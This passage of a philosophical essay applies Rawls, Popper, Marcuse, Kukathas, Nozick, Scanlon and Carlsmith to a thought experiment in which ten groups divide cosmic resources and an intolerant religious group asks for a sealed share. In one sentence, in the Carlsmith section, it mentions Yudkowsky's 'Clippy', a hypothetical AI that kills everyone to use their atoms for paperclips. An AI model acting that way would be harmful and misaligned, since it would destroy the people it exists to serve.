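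The best reply to Tan is Porter's *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration* (2012). On Porter's reading, Rawls starts from the rule that liberals owe a justification to anyone who complies with the liberal principles that apply to them. Critics usually assume instead that Rawls first decided which societies deserve toleration and then diluted his principles to suit them. Under Porter's rule, if some of those who comply can't accept a fully liberal justification, liberals must look for one they can accept. Kazanistan complies with the eight principles between peoples, which are the ones that apply to it as a people, so liberals owe it a justification that doesn't begin from free and equal citizenship. The same rule can produce different results at home, where the principles of a liberal constitution apply to each citizen.

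Maffettone, in *Toleration, decency and self-determination in The Law of Peoples*, thinks this answer is strong and also defends Rawls against the charge that a decent state must oppress its members to keep them loyal to one idea of the common good. Maffettone argues that every state restricts some differences, and that deciding which restrictions are oppressive requires a standard of justice. Critics who use a liberal standard assume from the start that every society ought to be liberal.

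If Porter's reading is correct, Rawls is not inconsistent, but that doesn't settle what liberals owe to a non-Muslim in Kazanistan who wants to be a judge. She may well accept every liberal principle, but Rawls's international principles are justified to her people as a whole, and her own government only has to answer her objections. Tan objects that Rawls's international theory lets peoples stand in for individuals in this way. Blake (2002), in *Toleration and Reciprocity*, argues that terms everyone can accept produce both stability and respect for individuals inside a state, but that between states one has to choose between the two. Rawls gives priority to stable and respectful relations between peoples and uses human rights to limit the harm this can do to individuals. Maffettone also finds a conflict, between the liberal account of justification and the liberal account of domestic justice,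 and doesn't claim to resolve it.

### The Observance under Rawls's two rules

The Observance does much worse than Kazanistan by Rawls's rules. Its treatment of apostates breaks his condition that people be able to practise other religions without fear. How badly it breaks that condition depends on the punishment. Rawls lets a decent people keep religious minorities out of high office, so a similar bar on apostates might pass, but prison or execution clearly would not. The Observance also aims to impose its religion on other societies, which a decent people may not try to do. Rawls did not apply either rule to sealed shares.

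The table applies the test of danger from section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* to relations between holders and sets it beside the test from *The Law of Peoples*. It includes the two holders described earlier whose intolerance runs in only one direction.

| Holder | Is the liberty of others in danger? (the rule for sects) | Is it a society in good standing? (the rule for peoples) |
|---|---|---|
| A share run like Kazanistan | No, so leave it alone | Yes |
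| The closed order: harsh to apostates, no interest in outsiders | No, so leave it alone | No, because it violates human rights |
| The free republic that would force its constitution on others | Only if it has the means | No, because its aims are aggressive |
| The Observance | Only if it has the means | No, on both grounds |

The closed order meets Rawls's rule for sects but not his rule for peoples, much as the Aztec-like society would. Section 35 contains no test of how a sect treats its members because the state already protects them. Separate peoples have no common police force, so Rawls makes the treatment of members a condition of good standing. A sealed share has no outside police either, so section 35 is a poor reason to leave the closed order alone, since its rule depends on a state that protects apostates.

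The two rules treat the republic differently because the rule for peoples considers its aims, while the other considers the danger it poses. A weak republic that wants to conquer others endangers nobody, but it fails the rule for peoples because it does not accept that it must pursue its ends peacefully. That failure alone does not justify a war against it, because Rawls still requires a reasonable belief that it seriously endangers others. The two rules therefore nearly agree about using force against an outward threat, but disagree about cruelty within a society's own borders.

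A member of the Observance might reply that the list of human rights is itself a liberal imposition. Catherine Audard reports a similar suspicion among cultural relativists such as John Gray and Barry Hindess, who think Rawls's theory can't escape its liberal origins. Tan defends Rawls by arguing that outlaws have refused principles that illiberal peoples accept too, and that even states that violate human rights deny doing so, which shows that they recognise the standard. But that evidence comes from states that want the approval of others. The Observance punishes apostates openly, as its law requires, and a holder that expects never to meet its neighbours has little reason to deny its violations.

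### What a sealed share takes away

Rawls's peoples trade, talk and watch one another, and a seal may allow none of this. Nearly everything he recommends against an outlaw depends on contact: public exposure, refusal of aid, exclusion from trade and, as a last resort, force. He can hope to persuade his Aztec-like society because it wants to trade. He says only that we have no way to influence primitive societies that have no contact with liberal or decent ones. The nine would likewise have no way to influence a sealed Observance, even if they concluded that it was an outlaw.

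They might not even be able to reach that conclusion. Whether a society is decent depends on details, such as whether officials answer dissenters and whether minorities live without fear. Outsiders learn these things from diplomats, traders and people who have left. Without such sources, the nine could judge only from the doctrine the Observance taught before the division.

Sealing the shares may also violate Rawls's requirement that a decent people let its members emigrate. To the objection that a right to leave is pointless without a right to be let in somewhere, he replies that many rights, including the right to marry, depend on a second party. That reply works as long as some country might accept the emigrant. If the terms of the division forbid anyone to cross between shares, no country can, even if it is willing. A sealed Kazanistan would then no longer be decent, even if its rulers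 changed nothing, so anyone who wants to apply Rawls's test to sealed shares has to allow people to leave them.

Sealing the shares also removes some of Rawls's reasons for tolerating decent peoples. Recognising another holder as an equal means little if the two never deal with each other again, and respect from liberal holders can't encourage reform in a share it doesn't reach. It would then be hard to tell Rawls's toleration from Tan's practical accommodation. Reform from within could still happen. The women of Kazanistan won theirs by persuading their own country's judges, which a seal would not have prevented. Reform in the Observance would require courts willing to hear objections to the religious law, and people who could raise them without being tried for apostasy.

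## Popper: keep the right to suppress those who refuse argument

Rawls's decent societies have officials who answer objections, but Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, worried about people who refuse to listen to objections. He left Vienna in 1937 for a university post in New Zealand. In a 1962 lecture, *The Erewhonians and the Open Society*, he recalled deciding to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) on the day he learned that Hitler had invaded Austria. His famous remarks on tolerating the intolerant fill one paragraph of a note at the back of that book.

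### Three paradoxes in one note

The note is number 4 to chapter 7, which is about political power. Popper thought Plato had misled philosophers by asking who should rule. Whether they answered "the wise", "the faithful" or "the proletariat", they tended to forget that even good rulers do terrible things when nobody checks them. Popper preferred to ask how institutions could stop bad rulers from doing too much damage.

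In the note he describes three principles that defeat themselves if nobody limits them. Complete freedom from restraint lets the bully enslave the meek. Unlimited tolerance lets the intolerant destroy the tolerant. Unlimited majority rule lets a majority hand power to a tyrant. (*The Open Society* introduces the paradox of tolerance as one of the "less well known" ones, but by now the paradox of democracy is the obscure one, as *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012) points out.)

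Popper thinks all three are easy to avoid if people demand a government that protects its citizens as equals, answers to the public, and tolerates everyone who is prepared to tolerate others.

Popper's paragraph on tolerance begins by predicting that the intolerant will destroy a society that tolerates them without limit and is not prepared to defend itself against them. The prediction does not apply to a society that lets a sect preach but would fight back if attacked, because that society's tolerance has a limit.

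Popper thinks suppressing intolerant philosophies would be "most unwise" as long as argument can counter them and public opinion can keep them in check. But he wants to keep the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers may prove unwilling to argue. Their leaders may denounce all argument, forbid them to listen to it, and teach them to reply with "their fists or pistols".

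Popper concludes that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, as incitement to murder is. This is hard to reconcile with what he has just said. If a movement preaches intolerance but argument and public opinion still hold it in check, he seems both to leave it alone and to outlaw it.

### The popular reading

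Many people know the paradox of tolerance from a cartoon in which Popper explains that a tolerant society must outlaw any movement that preaches intolerance and persecution. James Kierstead and Brian Boyd, in Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, point out that the cartoon omits Popper's two sentences on argument, public opinion and pistols. Without them, his paragraph looks like a case for banning intolerant opinions.

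Yascha Mounk collects examples of this use in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*. German writers have cited Popper in favour of banning the party Alternative for Germany, and a Brazilian magazine has cited him in favour of punishing Holocaust denial. British commentators have used the same argument against fundamentalist Islam and against Muslim immigrants from Pakistan. Mounk replies that "intolerant" covers both people who attack minorities or plan coups, whom no society can put up with for long, and people who hold ugly opinions but harm nobody physically. He argues that a free society may criticise and shun the second group and forbid them to discriminate in business, but may not jail them for their beliefs.

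Kierstead and Boyd found that Popper returned to the topic several times after 1945, including in a 1963 lecture in Delhi, a 1981 essay called "On Toleration", and several letters, although Mounk says he barely did. In Delhi he told a story about a community in the Indian jungle that died out because it held all life sacred, including tigers. "Unfortunately the tigers did not reciprocate," he said, and added that Hitler had not reciprocated the tolerance of the Weimar Republic either. In the 1981 essay he wrote that the duty to tolerate an intolerant minority ends when it begins to act violently, and that others should let its members publish their theories as long as they present them as rational proposals.

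Kierstead and Boyd conclude that Popper drew the line at violence, including direct incitement and credible threats. They acknowledge that his remarks are hardly a worked-out theory, and Popper seems to have agreed. When an editor asked to reprint the paragraph in 1978, Popper insisted on including all of it because he had made the point "only incidentally".

The popular reading is therefore wrong about when Popper would use force, but less wrong about what he would make a crime. The journalist Will Harvie argued in 2019, based on Popper's last sentence, that he would ban incitement as well as violence. Kierstead and Boyd accept this, but they think he meant incitement to violence, since he compares it with incitement to murder, kidnapping and the slave trade. Those comparisons show how seriously Popper took the offence, but they don't settle what it includes. He wrote "intolerance and persecution",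 which a government can carry out through courts and tax offices without physical violence.

### Where Popper is stricter than Rawls

Rawls thinks citizens owe toleration to a harmless sect even if it wouldn't tolerate them. Popper told his Delhi audience that the tolerant have no obligation to tolerate those who don't reciprocate. In the note he calls early suppression unwise, which is weaker than calling it unjust. If that were his final view, citizens who suppressed a harmless sect would be making a mistake but not wronging it. In 1981, however, he spoke of a duty, which brings him closer to Rawls.

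Popper's criminal law would also apply earlier than Rawls's rule of self-protection. Inciting someone to murder is a crime even if the listener does nothing. If incitement to persecution is the same kind of crime, the police could arrest a preacher whose sect is too weak to endanger anybody's liberty, which Rawls's rule would forbid. How Popper would treat McKinnon's milliners, who campaign lawfully to force bowler hats on other men, depends on what "incitement to intolerance" means. If it includes persuading voters to oppress a minority, the milliners are criminals on Popper's account, while McKinnon would protect them. If it means urging people to violence, Popper would leave them alone too.

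Popper also looks at different evidence from Rawls. Rawls asks whether liberty is in danger, which depends largely on how strong the sect is, while Popper asks how the sect's members treat argument, which outsiders can observe while it is still small. For example, a ban on reading the sect's critics is a warning sign even if the sect has only forty members.

Deeshaa's *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015), a blog post, quotes a harsher passage from a later collection of Popper's writings. Popper says that we must not trust religions that preach destruction and act on it, and that if we tolerate them "we become ourselves responsible for their deeds". He blames those who fail to act, while Rawls's rule for sects gives citizens a right to protect themselves.

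### Marcuse: stop them before they act

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought that waiting for violence meant acting too late. In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), he argues for withdrawing tolerance "before the deed", when a movement is still only speaking and printing. He would deny freedom of speech and assembly to groups that promote aggressive policies, armament, or racial and religious discrimination, and to groups that oppose extending public services, social security and medical care.

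American courts had used the phrase "clear and present danger" to decide when the government could punish speech. Marcuse objects that the speeches of Nazi leaders led so directly to massacre that nobody could stop it once the danger was clear. He writes that mankind would have had a chance of avoiding Auschwitz and a world war if Germany had withdrawn tolerance when those leaders began to campaign. He admits that only extreme danger to the whole of society can justify such censorship, but claims that society has been in extreme danger ever since.

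The other reason is an objection to Popper's preferred remedy, free discussion. Discussion favours the truth only if people can think for themselves and get reliable information. Marcuse believes that a few powerful interests control the media and that most people repeat their masters' opinions as if they were their own. On this view, treating all opinions equally is a kind of bias, because it preserves the advantage the powerful already have.

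The historical claim is hard to test. Mounk points out that the Weimar constitution allowed extensive censorship, so the republic had not committed itself to letting everyone speak. Several German states banned Hitler from speaking in public in the mid-1920s, and his party grew enormously after the bans ended. Marcuse could argue that the bans should have lasted longer, while others could argue that they did nothing to weaken Hitler's appeal.

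The more serious problem is deciding who gets to judge. Marcuse answers that everyone who has learned to think rationally and independently may decide which movements are regressive, and he expects few people in an indoctrinated society to qualify. But nobody can identify these people without already knowing which opinions are independent. Marcuse concedes much of this in a 1968 postscript, saying that his proposal presupposes the goal it is meant to achieve. Mounk adds that those who decide whom to censor are almost by definition the powerful. Having been persecuted also proves little about someone's fitness to judge. Marcuse gives the example of the friar Savonarola, whom the authorities burned, but who would himself have burned the heretic Fra Dolcino.

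Marcuse did not expect any existing government to adopt his plan, and he thought censorship already existed in a hidden form. But his list of targets shows how quickly the category can grow, from movements that promote aggression to people who want to spend less on medical care.

The same difficulty would arise if the nine applied Marcuse's rule to the Observance. Marcuse did not write about dividing resources, but a sealed share permits no later intervention, so the division would be their last chance to act before the deed. A follower of his would tell them to refuse the Observance its 10 units now. They could then divide those units among themselves, gaining about 1.1 each. In *Utopia and Violence*, a speech from 1947, Popper takes two rules from legal proceedings and applies them to opinions generally: hear both sides, and don't act as judge if you are a party to the case. The nine would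 break the second rule, because they would gain by ruling against the Observance.

### Is the Observance what Popper had in mind?

Popper never wrote about sealed shares either, so applying his note to the Observance extends it. His 1981 essay describes intolerant ideologies as those that require suppressing by force everyone who dissents. The Observance fits this description because it teaches that its law should bind people who reject it. The example does not specify whether the Observance forbids its members to listen to critics, but a law that punishes people for leaving has much the same effect, since listening to an argument is risky if being convinced by it is a crime.

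If the Observance were a sect in Popper's open society, his advice would be fairly clear. He would want other citizens to argue with its members, public opinion to make its harsher demands embarrassing, and the police to arrest anyone who attacked an apostate. He would keep the right to suppress the whole movement in case it took up arms.

### What the seal does to argument

Whether any of this is possible in a sealed share depends on what the seal keeps out. If it forbids only force, the other nine groups can still broadcast criticism into the Observance's territory. If persuasion also counts as acting on someone, they can't, and they lose both of the remedies Popper prefers to force. Nobody outside can argue with the members, and the leaders can't be embarrassed by outside opinion they never hear.

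Popper thought a movement's leaders were dangerous when they forbade their followers to listen to argument. A seal on messages would block outside argument without the leaders having to forbid it, and the nine would help enforce the seal. It would also keep the nine from seeing whether the leaders had forbidden argument, just as it would keep them from learning whether a holder was decent by Rawls's standards.

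A seal on messages also removes a pressure that Popper described in his 1962 lecture. He said that a closed society competing with an open one will probably allow its scientists some freedom, because otherwise it will stagnate. His example was the Soviet Union, which accepted relativity and quantum theory late, when it needed them for the arms race. A sealed holder has no competitor, so it has one less reason to let anyone think freely. The effect on the neighbours is harder to predict. If Popper is right that dogma stifles basic science, the Observance would probably fall behind them, which would make it less dangerous. But he thought that technology depended more on money than on new ideas, and the Observance would have 10 units to spend.

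Non-religious shares can have the same problem. In *Utopia and Violence* Popper argues that anyone who plans a society around a fixed ideal will end up using force. Reason can't prove that one ideal is better than another, so rival planners have to convert or crush one another. People's ideals also change over the long time the project takes, so the planners must suppress criticism at home to keep everyone working towards the original goal. Giving each ideal its own share deals with the rivalry between planners, but not with the suppression of criticism inside each share. A share founded to produce the greatest possible wellbeing for millions of years would have the same motive as the Observance to stop its members from changing their minds.

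### What the seal does to danger

The seal also removes most of Popper's reason for alarm. He predicts that the intolerant will destroy the tolerant, and a perfect seal prevents this however intolerant the Observance is. Popper preferred argument to suppression as a way to avert that outcome, but with a perfect seal the nine are just as safe without argument.

If the seal is perfect and permanent, it removes the danger to the nine. If they also care only about themselves, the paradox of tolerance gives them no reason to refuse either the share or the seal.

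If the seal can fail, the answer depends on a comparison that a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the ten groups remain in ordinary contact. In each century there is a 2% chance that the Observance attacks and an 8% chance that argument and example lead it to give up its wish to rule others, whichever comes first. The chance that it ever attacks is then 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%.

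Now suppose the seal is complete. Nothing gets in to change the Observance's mind, so it keeps its outward aim, and each century there is a 0.1% chance that the seal fails and it attacks. This is much safer for a long time, but the chance that an attack has happened passes 20% after about 22,000 years and keeps rising towards certainty. Light takes longer than that to cross the Milky Way, so people who plan to divide galaxies can't dismiss the later period as too remote to matter.

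A doctrine may also change without outside help. If the sealed Observance has a 0.4% chance per century of giving up its aim by itself, and the seal has a 0.1% chance per century of failing, the chance of an eventual attack is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), which is again 20%. In general, the better arrangement is the one with the higher ratio of the chance of a change of mind to the chance of an attack. With these numbers, the complete seal does better in the long run only if the Observance is more than four times as likely to soften by itself as the seal is to fail.

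A barrier that stops force but lets messages through does better than either. If it has a 0.1% chance of failure and there is an 8% chance of persuasion, the chance of an eventual attack is about 1.2%. This arrangement is closest to Popper's own advice because it blocks violence but allows argument.

It depends heavily on the 8%, however, and there is little evidence for any figure. Mounk observes that fifty years ago a large majority of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage deeply immoral, and that a large majority now accepts both. That is an impressive change, but it happened under fairly free debate, among people who could read, move and marry as they liked. It is weaker evidence about a community whose rulers control the schools and punish those who leave. Popper acknowledged that argument can't make people listen to argument. If the Observance's rulers jammed the broadcasts,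 the 8% would fall towards zero and the barrier would work just like a complete seal.

The Observance might also preach to the nine. Popper would accept that, since he expected open societies to answer bad arguments with better ones. But he distinguished argument from propaganda, and he said that anyone who argues must also be ready to be convinced. Nardo's firewalls would block both argument and propaganda.

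### Refuse the seal or refuse the share?

The argument so far has ignored the apostates. Popper's note is about a tolerant society defending itself, and it contains no rule for rescuing people in someone else's territory. But in this example the apostates are the ones whose doubts are met with fists, and a perfect seal guarantees that this can go on indefinitely. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper sees no reason why an international court and police force could not suppress the ill-treatment of minorities, along with aggression between nations. He lists this among the ideals worth pursuing, but a seal would forbid any such intervention on behalf of the apostates.

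A permanent seal also conflicts with Popper's note. He tells the tolerant to keep the right to use force, though he hopes they will seldom need it. People who agree to the seal give up that right, even in cases nobody has foreseen. On Popper's view, they would be wrong to agree even if they would never have used the right.

A follower of Popper should therefore object more to the seal than to the share. The Observance could have its 10 units and run them by its own law, provided messages can reach its members, members may leave, and an impartial body may step in when the rulers use violence against them. That body could not consist of the nine alone, because they would be parties to the case. These conditions go beyond anything Popper wrote, though each has a basis in his work.

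Suppose the Observance rejects the conditions and will accept only a sealed share. If it can't seize territory by itself, the nine could refuse, and its members would live among them as a sect, where argument has some chance of persuading them and the police protect apostates. If it is strong enough to start a war over the refusal, the choice is much harder. Popper allows for compromise where interests clash, and he cared more about avoiding violence than about being consistent, so he might have accepted the sealed share. But he also thought it right to resist aggression, and said in 1962 that Britain's declaration of war on Hitler had been overdue.

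The Observance's answer to the offer would be evidence of the kind Popper wanted, which a uniform seal would have concealed. A group that agrees to let critics be heard has shown some willingness to argue. A refusal proves less, because the Observance's rulers may be afraid of losing an argument, or they may fear that nine neighbours with nine tenths of the resources would use much more effective means than argument.

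## Non-interference: seal the share and leave it alone

Defenders of non-interference would have the nine hand over the 10 units without examining what the Observance teaches, and then stay out of its affairs for as long as it stays out of theirs. Unlike a follower of Popper, they would not ask the Observance to admit critics, let people leave or accept an outside court. They need not think well of the Observance. They doubt that any group has the standing to judge how another lives, and they fear the power needed to enforce such judgements.

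### Who is entitled to enforce justice?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a thorough version of this view in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a free society as a sea of islands, each an association with its own authority. An authority's standing rests on the acquiescence of the people under it, who may go along with it from conviction, from habit or because they have never considered anything else. Its rules need not be just, and its members need not have chosen them. Kukathas thinks that because people disagree about what justice requires, nobody is entitled to impose their own account of it on everyone else.

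Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of the book, that associations in this society set their own rules and enforce them on their members. Those who won't comply leave or are excluded. This freedom is useful even to people who don't care about freedom, because it lets them live by beliefs they never chose. Kukathas suggests that a fisherman might have more interest in shielding his view of the world from challenges than in challenging it himself, whereas Popper would have wanted him to hear the challenges.

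Kukathas was writing about associations within a society, so applying his view to shares of space extends it. On his view, the nine would ask only whether the Observance's members go along with its law, not whether the law is good. Most members presumably do, but the apostates don't, and in the archipelago they could go elsewhere.

### Nozick's three kinds of utopian

Nozick reaches a similar arrangement by considering how much people differ. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he argues that people and their relationships are so complex that, even if one ideal pattern for society existed, planners would be unlikely to find it. He proposes a framework in which groups can try out their own patterns and "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others" (quoted in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*). A minimal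 state maintains the framework by stopping communities from attacking one another and protecting anyone who wants to leave.

In *The framework for utopia*, Bader sets out Nozick's thought experiment about what makes a community a utopia. Suppose people could create worlds by imagining them, and the inhabitants of each world could do the same and move out. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Real communities can be stable in the same way, but Bader corrects for people who stay only because moving is expensive or because somebody forces them to, since their staying doesn't show that they like the place best. The Observance could last for a million years without being a utopia in this sense, because its law punishes people for leaving the faith.

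Nozick also sorts utopians by what they want for other people, as summarised in *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (A Thousand Nations blog, 2009). Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist so that those who wish to live in it can. Missionary utopians want everyone to join, but only by persuasion. Imperialistic utopians want "the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community" (Nozick, quoted in Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*).

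The framework can give existential utopians everything they ask for. It gives missionaries a fair chance to win converts, and they have no reason to want more, since they don't want converts who joined under threat. Imperialists want to impose their pattern on everyone, which the framework exists to prevent. Satisfying one of them would mean abolishing the framework for everybody else, however good the imposed pattern might be.

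The Observance is imperialistic by this classification, because it thinks its law should bind people who reject it. So is the free republic that would force its constitution on its neighbours. The closed order, which punishes its own apostates and ignores outsiders, is existential. A church that hoped the whole universe would convert but would never compel anyone would be missionary.

Nozick's minimal state could resist imperialists without refusing them a community, because it acts against aggression, and wanting to rule others is not yet aggression. It could let the Observance have its 10 units and use force only if the Observance tried to impose its law on another share. The three kinds of utopian would, however, differ in their loyalty to the framework. Existential utopians have every reason to defend it, and missionaries have a good reason. The Observance would support it only while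 it could do no better, or while it cared more about its own share than about its neighbours' errors.

A seal that blocks messages mainly restricts missionaries, because persuasion is the only method they allow themselves. A barrier that blocks only force is therefore closer to Nozick's scheme than a complete seal is.

Nozick's later work also gives less support to the Observance's internal law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he came to think that the only morality any society should coercively demand is an "ethics of respect", made up of negative rights (rights against being harmed or interfered with). Punishing apostasy seems hard to reconcile with that.

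### How much government the framework needs

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) explores what authority such communities would need above them. In it, a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony, and nobody vets the colonies' charters. Conservatives found towns that allow only wholesome films, followers of Ayn Rand abolish all business regulation, and people who want to lose weight settle somewhere that bans open boxes of doughnuts.

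There is still a central government, which Alexander calls UniGov, and its duties grow as he thinks of problems:

- It runs an army, paid for by all the communities, that stops any of them from invading another.
- It stops communities from harming one another indirectly, for example by emitting carbon.
- It forbids anyone to broadcast into a community that doesn't want the broadcasts.
- It protects people who want to leave. A daughter who rejects her parents' religion can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to stop her.
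- It enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities.

Alexander's UniGov also taxes people who move to a community for its schools and leave before paying for them. Apart from its work with children and taxes, he calls it a perfect night-watchman state, meaning a government that only keeps the peace. The exception is large, because UniGov can stop invasions without knowing anything about what a community believes, but it needs a representative in every school to protect children and would-be emigrants.

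An enforcer would have to carry out the first three duties to keep a share sealed, but carrying out the last two would break the seal. Whether the people inside are owed a way out is a separate moral question, but the answer largely determines how big the central power must be.

The force needed to stop invasions could be fairly small. If each of the ten groups gave 1 of its 10 units to a common force, that force would have 10 units and each group would have 9. It would be stronger than any single group, but not two acting together.

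Kukathas would distrust even that. His *E pluribus plurum* replies to Nozick's claim that the framework for utopia "is equivalent to the minimal state". According to Natural Rights Libertarian, Kukathas thinks no state remains a mere framework. A state's taxes could ruin communities that produce little surplus, and once it protects people's freedom to leave their communities, it must decide how easy leaving should be. It will also have its own interests and the force to pursue them.

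The blog answers that Nozick was describing an ideal state, which well-behaved people could form without violating anyone's rights, while Kukathas is complaining about actual states. That is fair to Nozick but doesn't help the nine much, because they would need an actual enforcer. The blog also argues, more usefully for them, that anarchy is violent where it exists today, and its author knows of no orderly anarchy that protects rights. The ten groups would be in an anarchy if nothing enforced their agreement.

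### What separation makes easier

Groups that can't stand each other would find it easier to live apart, partly because they couldn't attack each other. T. M. Scanlon's *The Difficulty of Tolerance* (1996) gives a less obvious reason. Scanlon, a philosopher, is not religious and doesn't mind how others worship. Yet he concludes, after first supposing otherwise, that religious toleration requires a sacrifice from him. He would be very unhappy if nearly everyone in his society became devout and religion dominated public debate, even if the law still protected his right to stay out of it.

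Scanlon uses the term "informal politics" for the way people gradually change what is normal by setting examples, raising children, making films and winning admirers. He thinks everyone has a legitimate interest in how society changes. For example, he does not want nude bathing to become so common that people stare at him for wearing a swimsuit. Toleration requires him to accept that his opponents are as entitled as he is to influence the outcome, which he describes as risky and frightening.

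Separate shares remove that burden. If the Observance lives in its own share, it has no influence on what the nine's children think is normal, and the nine have no influence on the Observance's children. Each group can stop worrying that its own society will become foreign to it. If the groups shared one society, they would have to accept that risk for as long as they lived together, and a doctrine that gained converts would frighten its rivals even if it never broke a law.

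Sealing the shares also takes away Scanlon's reason for tolerance. He values tolerance because it lets people who disagree treat one another as fellow citizens. Without it they are "just rival groups contending over the same territory", which is bad because they must live together anyway. The ten groups would stop contending by dividing the territory, but they would lose the relationship that Scanlon wanted tolerance to protect.

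Scanlon also argues that parents can't be sure their children will want the same society they do. Someone who thinks dissenters have no right to shape society must therefore think the same of his own child if the child dissents, and this applies within a share too. Scanlon allows churches and political parties to exclude people who reject their beliefs, because membership would otherwise lose its point, but he denies political societies this freedom because people are born into them. The Observance's share would be both a church and a political society. Its first settlers might all be believers, but their grandchildren would be members by birth.

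### Neighbours who want paperclips

Even with the shares separated, the nine may still hate what goes on in the Observance's share, although it never reaches them. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, calls wishes about what others do in their own space "meddling preferences". Clippy is a nickname for an AI in a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its only goal is to make paperclips, and it kills everyone because it can use their atoms.

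Carlsmith changes the example to a human sect whose members are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and who spend their money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens and garages. Most people would find this pointless, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or watch bad television. On this account, Clippy is frightening because it murders people and takes their things, not because it has odd taste in objects.

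He extends this to AI systems with minds much stranger than any sect's. If they count morally and come to share the world with humans, he thinks having different values is not enough reason to shut them out. They could, for example, make paperclips in their own backyards. He is unusually open to including AI systems that may not be conscious, though he is unsure about this.

This is the furthest extension of non-interference, but it has limits. Carlsmith would not let people abuse their children at home, turn their backyards into torture chambers, or own slaves who can suffer. He also thinks some human rights abuses within a country justify crossing its border. He compares two imaginary alien species. One spends everything it has on paperclips and has very little happiness but no suffering, and he thinks humans should mostly leave it alone. The other, from a story by Yudkowsky, eats its own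 conscious children, and in the story humans intervene by force. Carlsmith agrees that preventing that kind of harm can justify force.

So Carlsmith does apply a test to what happens inside a share, but the test is for harm, not for whether the holder's aims are worthwhile. The Observance might pass if it fined apostates, but not if it tortured them. Carlsmith says little about cases in between, such as a few years in prison, and admits that drawing these lines takes work and relies on values that not every agent would hold.

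Carlsmith also considers a case in which the paperclip sect legally ends up with most of the resources in the universe. He would regard that as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks competing with the sect for unclaimed galaxies is different from defending oneself against an invader and doesn't justify the same violence. By the same reasoning, the nine could bargain hard to keep the Observance's share small because they dislike its doctrine, but that dislike would not justify seizing the share later.

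### Would it matter who got the resources first?

Another reason to skip the test comes from economics. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), argue that markets and democracy should govern the far future, including space. They picture some planets governing themselves with little outside input, while large regions agree to basic ground rules for peaceful relations. Wider federations require less of their members. An illiberal planet could presumably fit this arrangement, though Goldstein and Salib don't discuss what it could do to its inhabitants.

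They think it matters little who gets resources first. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and anyone who hoards it risks losing out when others invent a substitute. If that is right, the Observance would eventually sell any star systems it had little use for, and the nine need not worry about its doctrine when they divide the units.

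This argument depends on trade, which a seal forbids. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that permanently fixed values might do little damage if the agents who hold them take part in efficient, democratically governed markets. A sealed Observance would not trade with outsiders, and it would be governed by religious law instead of democratically. They also use "welfare" to mean satisfied preferences, and they concede that fixed values are more worrying if some things are good regardless of what people want.

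They also see reason for calm in the hardship of isolation. A visionary who retreats to the desert to escape unwelcome truths may die there, and his creed may die with him. But the nine would be giving the Observance 10 units and a guarantee against invasion, so it could live in isolation quite comfortably.

### The charge that it creates private tyrannies

Leaving every holder alone includes leaving alone those that enslave people. Kukathas forcefully makes this objection to his own view in his 2001 lecture *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*. He describes two imaginary societies founded on the principle that nobody may start using or threatening force against another person or their property.

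In the Federation of Liberty, libertarians apply the principle to their own conduct. They use force only in self-defence, so they leave alone communities that reject libertarian ideas. Some of these communities persecute dissenters, prevent people from leaving, or raise children who never learn that another life is possible. Some may keep slaves. Outsiders can broadcast into these communities but can't insist that the rulers let the signal through. Victims may appoint someone to rescue them, but would-be rescuers may not force their way in to find out who wants rescuing. Kukathas accepts that the Federation might contain no community that values liberty.

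In the Union of Liberty, the principle protects everyone everywhere, and outsiders may intervene to enforce it. People can live under strict rules only if they have agreed to them. Kukathas thinks the Union would have to suppress groups such as the Hutterites, Christians who hold their property in common, because they don't tell their members of their right to leave. It would also have trouble with families, since parents restrict their children without their consent.

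The Union's deeper problem is that communities disagree about what liberty requires, so it needs a court with authority over all of them to settle these disagreements and decide who may intervene. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture that court. He adds that its power would not even guarantee liberty, since the American constitution, in his view the most libertarian the world has known, allowed slavery. Though he calls the choice unhappy, he prefers the Federation because it doesn't try to remedy abuses of power by creating a greater power.

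The ten groups have a particular reason to fear capture. If a court could take the share of any holder it found intolerant and divide the units among the rest, expelling the Observance would give each of the others 1.1 more units, the same gain as refusing it a share. Expelling a second group would raise their holdings to 12.5 units each. Six groups would have a majority on the court, and by finding the other four intolerant they could raise their holdings to 16.7 units each.

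I find this a strong reason not to let the groups judge one another's doctrines, but a weaker defence of leaving slaves where they are. Someone who cares most about the slaves may reasonably prefer the risk that the court is captured to the certainty of slavery. Kukathas also claims that the two societies are the only possibilities. Rawls's conditions on decent peoples look like something in between, since they forbid slavery and persecution without requiring a liberal constitution. Kukathas could answer that somebody must interpret even a short list of conditions, and that short lists grow, as UniGov's did. But groups would at least have less reason to capture a court that could only stop violations and never redistribute shares.

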